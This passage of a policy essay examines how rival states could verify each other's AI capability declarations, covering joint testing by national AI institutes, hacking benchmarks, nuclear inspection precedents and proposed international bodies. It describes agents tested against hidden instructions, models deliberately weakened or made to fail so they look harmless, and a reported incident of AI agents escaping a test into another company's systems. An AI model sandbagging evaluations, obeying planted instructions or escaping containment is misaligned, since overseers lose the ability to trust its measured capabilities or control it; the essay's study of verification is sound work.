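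The agents did badly on these tasks, with one behaving safely in about 46% of cases on average across the languages and the other in about 23%. Agents were also harder than chatbots for judge models to mark. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judge models disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. The members had learned from the previous exercise, though, and used two judge models instead of one and kept the automatic verdicts off the annotators' main marking sheets.

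A model could still score well on safety only because it was not very capable. In Farsi, both models resisted hidden instructions better than in English, but they also failed much more often to operate their tools. The Canadian institute, which analysed the results, suspected that the models were failing to carry out the instructions rather than refusing to. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more competent in it. B should likewise be wary if A declares that a model "did not complete" an attack, because a more capable version might complete it.

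Two institutes reported different figures from the same data set. The Canadian institute's chapter on Farsi gives the better model's overall pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French institute's chapter on French gives 60%. One of them may have left out responses that nobody could classify. The difference is small, but it arose even though both institutes had Singapore's marking guide and automatic calculator.

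The hacking part resembles A's simulated attack more closely. The British, European and Australian teams gave two models 119 puzzles in which the model must break into a system or a file to find a hidden string of text. The 40 hardest came from a benchmark called Cybench, and the other 79 from one called Intercode. The United States did not take part, but the testers used Cybench software that its centre had written. Each team ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per puzzle. The teams then changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, the stronger model, labelled Model E, solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and 10.5% of the Cybench ones. Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

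Several settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Extra instructions to reason step by step made no significant difference, and scores were slightly lower with them. In the pilot's reading test, by contrast, better prompts had coincided with much higher scores. The testers also doubled the amount of text a model could produce per attempt. This brought almost no extra successes, even though Model E had been hitting the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, because the model was mostly repeating itself without making progress. Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might make better use of a higher limit.

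A and B therefore couldn't reuse a list of the important settings from one test to the next. They would first have to try out a few tasks on each new model, as Seah and colleagues recommend. They would also have to decide who runs this trial and who chooses the settings afterwards.

Faults in the test environment may have distorted the scores more than the settings did. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the model could not download a file that a person could open in a browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The affected puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may have been too low. In a declaration based on ten runs, like A's, a wrong filename could reduce six successes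 to two.

A state that wanted to look harmless could plant an error of this kind or leave one uncorrected. B would have a good chance of noticing if it could read the transcripts of failed runs, but almost none if it received only the score.

An error in the published report illustrates the same point. The report's detailed analysis found that Model E did worse at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, and that Model F was not affected. The report's list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. Someone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

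The main statistical analysis in the hacking part estimates the effects of the model, the benchmark, the prompt, the tools and other settings, but not the effect of the institute that ran the test, which also matters to B. The pilot therefore remains the best published evidence of how much a score depends on who is testing.

### The American and British institutes went further in private

The three exercises mostly used models that anyone could download. Britain and the United States have also tested commercial models together before release, which is much closer to what a declaration would require.

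The U.S. and UK institutes cooperate under a memorandum that their governments signed in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they would share technical research and information about the capabilities and risks of AI systems. The institutes also planned to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. These were mostly statements of intent, and the announcement describes no procedure for settling disagreements over results.

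In November and December 2024 the institutes published their findings on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. Each institute ran its own tests, chosen to complement the other's, and they reported the results together. Readers got a wider picture of each model but, unlike in the pilot, not two independent measurements of the same thing. If one institute had overlooked a dangerous ability, the other would have caught it only where their tests overlapped.

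Still, these tests show that a foreign government's institute can examine an unreleased American model alongside its American counterpart. Britain did not have to rely on the American institute's account of what the models could do. But Britain is a close ally, and both developers had agreed to the joint tests.

### The Network since the last exercise

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The American centre hosted a meeting of members in San Diego that month, and Britain became coordinator for 2026. The United States had remained a member even though it did not take part in two exercises.

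In February 2026 the members published eight points they agreed on and five questions they had not settled. Most of the agreed points are uncontroversial. For example, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, report their uncertainty, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The open questions are more of a problem for a declaration. Members had not agreed how flexible a reporting template should be, or how much to reveal about tests of dangerous capabilities.

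In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science then published its best-practice guide for automatically graded tests. The guide adopts preregistration from the pilot: testers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they receive the model. If A did this and gave B a copy of these documents, A would find it much harder to run five batches and declare the most convenient one.

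The guide also tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, including the exact versions of the model and the code. With those logs, B could score A's runs again itself, but it still could not check A's choice of model.

Under the guide, evaluators should always mark responses by the same criteria, but they may need different prompts to elicit each model's best performance. This is sound advice, but it means that two institutes could both follow the guide and still repeat the disagreement over the reading test. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so A and B would have to decide for themselves how many successes in ten make a model dangerous.

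Neither the February statement nor the July guide mentions a fourth joint exercise. The American and British institutes still work together on methods, and the guide cites a paper they wrote together on analysing test logs.

### Would a rival have believed these results?

No government had much to lose in any of the three exercises. UK AISI describes the main aim of the agent exercise as understanding problems of method, not measuring the models. If a model scored badly, no member had to withdraw a declaration or explain itself to an adversary. The institutes were frank about their mistakes, which was easier with so little at stake. A's institute might not hand over its logs as readily if a fault in its code had made A's best model look safe.

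The exercises also did not address whether an institute would favour its own country's companies. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the language exercise but do not reveal which scores belong to which. One model, Mistral Large, is French, and the French institute helped score the responses. Nothing suggests that it was lenient, but outsiders cannot check. Keeping the scores anonymous is a reasonable courtesy to developers when the exercise is about testing methods, but a declaration has to name the model, and B would most closely examine the scores that A's institute gave to A's own companies.

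China would have a further reason for doubt. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that one of the agency's aims in the Network is to "counter authoritarian influence". Other members may not share that aim, and it doesn't make the technical advice worse. But China could hardly regard the group as neutral, and would have little reason to accept a result just because the Network's members had agreed on it.

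A and B could borrow the routine that worked in the pilot, in which two or more teams run the same test separately, compare scores, and open their code and logs to each other when the scores differ. This was easy with public questions and a downloadable model, but the logs of a secret hacking test would contain the material each side wanted to protect.

Partners could also learn something about trust without a rival taking part. One institute could deliberately weaken a model, or put less effort into eliciting its capabilities, while the others tried to detect this from the scores and logs. None of the three exercises included such a test.

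## Could rival states test each other's models with a joint team?

Rival states have checked each other's nuclear technology before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device while scientists from the other side measured the explosion with their own instruments. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. These governments had to agree on who would bring the equipment, what visitors could see and who would report the result, and A and B would have to do the same.

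### Nevada and Kazakhstan, 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side could estimate the size of the other's explosions from their seismic waves, but the strength of the waves also depends on the rock. The rock at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion looked bigger there. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists disagreed. The United States still hadn't ratified the treaty in 1988.

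American officials wanted a more direct method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the device, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. Electrical pulses show how fast the cable shortens, which lets physicists calculate the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two sides tried both methods on an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

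*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* says the experiment helped advance arms control agreements. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol, which allowed on-site cable measurements of any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December.

Several features made the experiment acceptable. Each side opened its own site within a month of visiting the other's, and neither had to trust the other's instruments. The visitors came to measure only the explosive yield, which didn't help them build a better bomb. Both sides took precautions to stop the cables from picking up signals that might reveal the bomb's design. The experiment was also a trial of methods, so neither government risked a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

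### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil each began a secret uranium enrichment programme under military government. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at higher concentrations, a bomb. From 1987 the countries' civilian presidents visited each other's once-secret plants. In 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded a shared agency, ABACC, in Rio de Janeiro to check that they did.

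Brazil and Argentina each declare how much nuclear material their plants hold. Inspectors from each country then check the other's plants, for instance by weighing containers, taking samples and placing seals. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear organisations, and ABACC borrows them for inspections. A commission with two members from each country governs ABACC. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the plants and draws its own conclusions.

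Argentina and Brazil had similar nuclear programmes, and neither had a bomb, so they gave up about the same amount of secrecy. Both had long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons, so a scheme of their own was easier to accept. They also found ways to protect designs. Brazil has kept the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, while inspectors measure the uranium going in and out.

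A joint team could test a model in much the same way, sending it tasks and reading its answers without seeing its parameters. But Argentina and Brazil had spent years improving relations before they founded ABACC. Their experience shows that former rivals can inspect each other for decades, not that inspection can create trust between states as hostile as the United States and China.

### What is different about software

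A visitor could carry a copy of a model out of a test site, which isn't possible with a bomb. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so nobody would find anything missing. ABACC's inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the declared amount, but A and B would have no similar way to account for copies of a model or for models that A had never declared.

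B's testers could take away useful information even without the parameters. Developers can train one model on another's answers, so a long record of A's model planning network attacks might help B train its own. The testers would also see what A measures, which hints at the skills A considers important and gives B a target for training.

Joint testing can also reveal prompting methods to a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of asking a model to think step by step. This markedly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. A good elicitation method can therefore make a rival's model more useful as well as its tests more accurate, whereas better measurement of nuclear explosions in 1988 did not improve the bombs.

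### Whose room, whose computers, whose tasks?

A and B would disagree about almost every part of the arrangement. The table covers the case where A is the host and wants a low score to reassure B.

| Decision | A would prefer | B would prefer | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Its own data centre | A site that A does not control | A's data centre, in a room that B searches first |
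| Computers | Its own | Its own | A's computers run the model, and B's run the simulated networks |
| Tasks | Tasks it has seen | Tasks that A has not seen | Each side writes half, and they draw lots on the day |
| Watching | B sees only the scores | B sees and copies everything | B reads the transcripts on site but takes no copies |
| Signature | One report that needs A's consent | Freedom to issue its own report | Both sign a record of the facts and write separate conclusions |
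| Disagreement | The lower score stands | The higher score stands | The record gives both scores and how each team got them |

Where to run the tests is probably the easiest decision, because A is very unlikely to send its best model abroad. Testing in a third country would still require A to move the model there, and that country would need powerful computers that both sides trusted.

The Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, offers a way to handle equipment. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or provide its own aircraft. Similarly, B could send two identical computers to A's data centre. A would choose one for the test and take the other apart to look for hidden recording devices. If B had tampered with both, the computer used in the test would be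 compromised, but B would run a large risk that A would discover the tampering in the other.

### One test day

Suppose A and B agree to jointly test A's leading model, with a matching test of B's model a week later. Six weeks beforehand, A gives B a digital fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters calculated from its parameters. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint. Each side also writes twenty simulated networks and hands over their fingerprints, so neither can alter its tasks later.

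At eight in the morning, B's testers arrive at A's data centre without their phones and search the room. The developer's engineers load the model, and a program that both sides have examined calculates its fingerprint, which matches. B now knows that A has loaded the model it chose six weeks ago. It does not know whether A has a stronger one, or whether the computers will still be running this one after lunch. (A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran, might solve the second problem.)

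The teams draw ten networks from each side's list, then spend the rest of the morning trying prompts and tools on practice networks. A's testers have worked with the model for months, so a low score from B's testers will mean little if they have only these three hours. A would therefore have to give B several weeks of supervised access before the test day, which would increase the risk of leaks.

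In the afternoon each team makes one attempt at each of the twenty networks. The teams start scoring at six. B's testers ask to read the transcripts of the failed runs, because a wrong filename or a broken download could make a capable model fail. A lets the testers read them on a screen but not copy anything.

In the evening B's team leaves with a short signed record and whatever its members can remember. A's computers have processed B's prompts and the text the model saw while attacking B's ten networks. A could train its next model to solve those networks, or to fail on them so that the model looks harmless. B should therefore never reuse those networks in a secret test, and a joint test every few months would require a steady supply of new ones.

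The value of joint testing to B depends on how much access A allows. Suppose the joint team misses 18% of dangerous models through honest error and B, with its own people on the team, puts the chance of concealment at only 2%. Together these give roughly the 20% miss rate assumed earlier for a joint team, which leaves B's doubt at about 12%. If A restricts practice time so much that honest misses rise to 35%, B's doubt falls only to about 20%. That is still better than the 26% left by the suspected institute's report, but much of the benefit is lost. All these figures are invented.

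### What if the two halves disagree?

Because both teams attempt both sets of networks, they can look for the source of a disagreement. Suppose they get these results:

| | A's ten networks | B's ten networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's testers | 2 | 3 | 5 of 20 |
| B's testers | 6 | 7 | 13 of 20 |

The choice of networks makes little difference. The model does much better with B's testers on both sets, so the likely cause is elicitation. On A's networks alone, the gap between 2 and 6 successes in ten could easily be chance. If both teams had a 40% chance of success on every run, they would differ by at least four successes in ten about 11% of the time. Across both sets, a gap as wide as 5 against 13 successes in twenty would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

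Averaging the two sides' results as a compromise would hide a warning. B's testers succeeded in 65% of their runs, but the combined score is 18 of 40, or 45%, which is below the 50% danger level that A and B agreed on.

In a capability test, the higher score deserves more weight if it was obtained honestly. If the model broke in and copied the protected file, it can do so, even if it failed with someone else's prompts. A should check the transcripts to make sure B's testers didn't give the model a solution. If they didn't, A's lower score doesn't refute B's higher one. In both halves of the 1988 experiment, by contrast, a reading above the true yield was just as wrong as one below it.

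A single report that needs both signatures is risky because A could block a result it dislikes by refusing to sign. A and B could instead sign only the record of what happened, including the model's fingerprint, the settings and the outcome of each run. Each government would then draw its own conclusion, as ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency do after their inspections.

### How dangerous is it for rivals to cooperate on testing?

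*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* is the closest thing to a published risk assessment of a joint team. It rates four areas of work against four risks: cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

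| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
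| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

It concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't advise against cooperating on the latter two. The main risk it identifies in evaluations is that national security information could leak. Tests for false or biased content carry much less of this risk, but B would also learn much less from them about what it fears.

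According to the paper, joint testing is riskier than sharing a benchmark, because a rival gets access to the model and perhaps to the computers around it, but there is little chance that the rival could do harm this way completely undetected. That seems more plausible for tampering than for gathering information, because A might find a backdoor in B's software but could hardly detect that a visitor had remembered a clever prompt.

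These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. All the experts worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese group might rate some risks differently. The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation for later work, so a moderate risk is no reason to reject a joint test if the alternative is a declaration that nobody believes.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in 2026. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He added that the United States could have this discussion because it was in the lead (Avcioglu 2026, *US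 can hold AI talks with China*).

According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Bessent spoke of putting in "US best practices, US values" and then rolling them out to the world, which is not an exchange between equals. China might accept some American methods because they work well, but it has little reason to let its rival decide alone what counts as a good test.

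In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The incident channel is useful, but governments would use it to warn each other about something that has already gone wrong, whereas a declaration covers what a model could do.

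Even the channel requires arrangements that may not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He also thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

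In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent made the statement most directly relevant to testing, though it described an expectation rather than an agreement. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives the same account of his prepared remarks.

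Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. He does not mention model tests in the article. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

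The written statements issued after the talks did not mention the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work in practice. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said the two countries would work together on moderate safety rules. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

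### Exchanging methods is not testing together

If American and Chinese officials exchange methods, they might discuss how many runs a test needs, how to record settings or how to check automatic marking. They could do this with documents alone, without access to each other's models, computers or secret tasks. In the terms of *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, such an exchange could be coordination, in which states pursue a common goal separately, while a joint test is collaboration, because they do the work together.

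Such an exchange would mostly fall under protocols, which the paper rates as minimal risk on every criterion. The risk would rise if the officials went on to share their best elicitation methods. The paper describes a Cold War precedent for sharing only low-risk information. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. These early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

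An exchange would help B interpret A's declaration. For instance, B could see that A's standard method allows only ten runs, and ask for more. But B still wouldn't know whether A had followed the method or tested its best model. Even this modest step could be awkward for the US government, which has withheld key documents about its own testing framework from an American nonprofit.

A full joint test would need much more. A Chinese team would have to get past American rules on who may use the most capable models. The Commerce Department's new limits on remote access to advanced chips, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, might also apply. Bessent has called Chinese models dangerous and said that attackers use them, and he considers the American lead the best defence. An administration with that view could well decide that Chinese testers would learn too much from an American model.

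As a smaller first step, each country could choose an open-weight model from one of its own companies, and both institutes could test the two models at home using the same written method. They would then compare scores and logs, as the three institutes did in the Network's pilot. Neither side would have to admit visitors or reveal a secret model, and they could use only tasks they were willing to publish. They would learn how much their results differ, including on models that each side has an interest in making look safe.

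## Could a neutral international body do the testing?

A joint test requires A to let its rival's staff into its data centre. A might prefer to admit testers who work for neither government, and B would have less reason to doubt them than to doubt A's own institute. No international body appears to test AI models for this purpose yet, but executives, politicians and researchers have proposed several. Most of the proposals are based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and to check that states do not divert it to weapons.

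### Few of the proposals start with testing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called in February 2026 for an international body resembling the IAEA. In July he gave more detail in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wants a US-led forum of government representatives and independent experts. It would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

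B would want this kind of analysis, but Altman's outline, as SiliconANGLE reports it, does not specify whether the experts would run tests or review developers' results. China would also doubt that an American-led forum can be impartial. If the United States chose the tasks or appointed the testers, Beijing would probably treat the forum's findings on American models much like CAISI's. The offer of access to AI gives other states a reason to join, but they would also have reason to avoid offending the country that supplies it.

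Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also want such an organisation to help the world act together to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. A single test score could then delay a company's product or a country's whole programme, so testers would face much more pressure than in a simple exchange of information.

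Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a slower route. He imagines an International AI Agency that grows out of the network of national institutes in five phases:

1. The institutes evaluate a new generation of models.
2. They set up ways to share data and test together.
3. Governments turn the institutes' practice into common standards at AI summits.
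4. The agency begins to check compliance, for instance by comparing what companies publish with what independent testers find.
5. Its auditors try out inspections of the largest data centres.

Even these inspections might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering, so that companies would not have to reveal trade secrets. Belfield thinks states could in time let the auditors run evaluations in the data centres, but he notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. For many years, then, the AI agency could tell B whether A's institute had followed the common standard, but it would not retest A's model to see whether the institute had missed something.

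States would have a strong incentive to join, because a companion treaty would bar non-members from importing the most advanced AI chips. But Belfield expects an agency of American allies, without China. He cites the general antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would mostly reassure states that already trust one another.

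*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead put the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an executive council that oversees a technical body. The technical body would review models, but the draft relies mainly on limits to computing power. It prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Inspectors can check these limits by monitoring chips, without having to find the best prompts for a model.

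As methods improve, a fixed limit on computing power allows increasingly capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10^24 operations could therefore produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. The draft agreement restricts research into better methods to prevent this. If some of that research continued anyway, the council would need capability tests to find out.

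*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in asking for mandatory tests of AI models before release. They also want United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Someone would have to measure the models' capabilities for the body to verify compliance or know when a threshold had been crossed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the appeal.

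The next two appeals gave an international body an even smaller role in testing. In October around 400 scientists asked for a body that would set standards for containing models with strong hacking abilities and keep a register of incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In November governments and seven companies backed the Paris Call, a statement initiated by President Emmanuel Macron. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the statement supports independent assessments and a public directory of non-sensitive results. B could learn something from such a directory, but it would leave out the sensitive results that B most wants to see.

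| Proposal | The body's part in evaluation | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Analyses capabilities and risks | The United States leads; China's role is unclear |
| Belfield's agency | Sets and monitors standards; may run tests much later | The United States and its allies, probably without China |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Reviews models, but relies mainly on limits to computing power | Both, each with a veto |
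| September 2026 call | Sets standards and verifies compliance | Neither signed |

The American government opposes a global regulator. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. That position is more favorable to an international body, but it does not commit China to admitting testers.

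### The UN's AI bodies read and talk

The United Nations already has two AI initiatives that people could mistake for a testing body. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs. Its members assess evidence that other people have produced. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* quotes the panel as calling the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. The panel could reach this judgement without testing any model itself.

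The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for talks, due to meet in May 2027. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the Dialogue. Biometric Update describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN hosts coordination, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce rules and independent evaluators check compliance.

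The panel could still advise A and B on whether ten runs are enough, or whether a method of automatic marking can be trusted. But it could not tell B whether A's figure of 2 in 10 is right without access to the model and people to test it. At the Security Council, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess advanced models and check each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. National institutes or a new body could run such systems equally well.

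### How the IAEA judges a state

The IAEA has decades of experience checking what states declare, and it does not rely on a single test. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information. States declare their nuclear material and plants. Inspectors take measurements and collect other data on site. Analysts gather news, scientific papers, commercial announcements and information other governments choose to share. About once a year, the agency compares all of this to decide whether the state has kept its obligations, a process called state evaluation.

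Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the material that states had declared. The agency learned the value of looking beyond it after the Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. For some states, the IAEA now concludes only that declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, but it may conclude this about *all* nuclear material in states that have accepted broader inspections. An AI body would also have to distinguish between finding that a state's declared model is below the danger level and finding that the state has no model above it.

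Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail. The easiest to copy is the database in which the agency collects public information. Software searches for chosen keywords twice a day and tags each item it finds by country and facility. Analysts, each responsible for several countries, then confirm or discard the items. An AI version could collect model announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records for chips. Krawec rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission.

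She gives a medium rating to a voluntary scheme in which developers publish more than the law requires, such as incident reports and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. In the IAEA's scheme, states can also report more often than required, for instance monthly instead of yearly. Frequent reporting would matter even more for AI, because a yearly declaration could miss several new models.

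The hardest tool to copy is the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential inventory of the chips and other hardware in a data centre. She gives this a low rating because it needs an authority that can force companies to report, and none exists.

Suppose A declares a model that completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs. The body's analysts notice that the developer has bought far more chips than this model needed, and that its engineers have mentioned a newer system at a conference. The data centre's inventory confirms that the chips are there. The body still does not know what the newer system can do, but it now knows which model to ask for. These tools therefore help most in checking A's choice of model, which a single test cannot do. They would do little to improve elicitation once the testers have the model.

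AI evidence would also be harder to cross-check. A nuclear plant's records of material received, processed and shipped must add up, within measurement error, but nobody can calculate from an inventory of chips how good a model trained on them should be at hacking. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She suggests starting with a research initiative on verification, perhaps within the OECD, rather than a new treaty body.

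### What makes a body neutral?

B would want to know who can overrule the testers, who pays them, where they come from and which of them A can keep out, because having many members does not make an organisation neutral.

The IAEA has a board of 35 states. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the IAEA's member states elect the other 22. The board votes, so a state under suspicion can't block a finding alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead let the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions. Their council, which would act by consensus, would also have to approve short-notice inspections, so on the face of it either power could stop an inspection on its own soil. The two powers might refuse to join on any other terms, but each would then be relying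 on a tester that the other could stop.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 states on the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. No member is known to have ever demanded one. A government may hesitate to accuse another in public, or fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. An AI body would do better to test leading models on a fixed schedule, so that no state has to accuse another.

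Funding can also compromise a neutral body, though less visibly. IAEA members contribute on a scale based on the United Nations' own, and the United States provides about a quarter of the regular budget. A state with such a large share can do considerable damage just by paying late. An AI testing body would face the same risk, and it would also depend on developers if they donated the computing time for tests of their own models.

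IAEA inspectors are not allowed to take instructions from their own governments, but states still care about their nationality. If the testers of A's model were mostly A's citizens, B would discount their report. If they were mostly B's citizens, A would worry about the same leaks as in a joint test. The body could recruit testers from other countries, but few people have the skills, and many of them come from the United States, Britain or China.

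A state can also refuse particular inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several, and the IAEA's director general said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. A could use a similar right to reject the people who are best at getting models to hack. B would then have less reason to trust a reassuring report from the remaining testers. The body could limit the number of refusals and report each one to B.

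The host government may keep out a whole institution. For a time, the Trump administration stopped American developers from giving UK AISI early access to their models. According to CNA, it lifted the block on 11 October 2026. The administration would presumably treat an international body no better than a close ally's institute unless a treaty obliged it to.

### Bombs fell on Iran anyway

A neutral body could have all these protections and still fail to prevent a crisis. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues this in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, though he supports the idea of such a body. He thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and the AI systems in them, and credibility with almost every state. In his view, the real IAEA largely has comparable access and credibility in its own field. Hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions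 about Iran, but bombs were falling on the country when he wrote the paper.

In Brundage's view, agreement on the facts could not remove the conflict of interests between Iran and Israel. Iran seemed to believe, or at least to be considering the idea, that nuclear weapons would make it safer, while Israel felt less safe. An inspector cannot settle such a dispute, and an AI body would face similar ones, especially if its members could agree only on rules against the worst risks.

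He also describes a "last mile" that inspectors find hard to cover. They can measure enriched uranium much more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about what Iran had decided. For AI, a body might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest. It also couldn't easily tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

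The last mile is more dangerous when there is little time to respond. Nuclear experts use "breakout time" to mean the period between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at about a year, which would leave time for negotiation. Brundage thinks some important changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others may take months.

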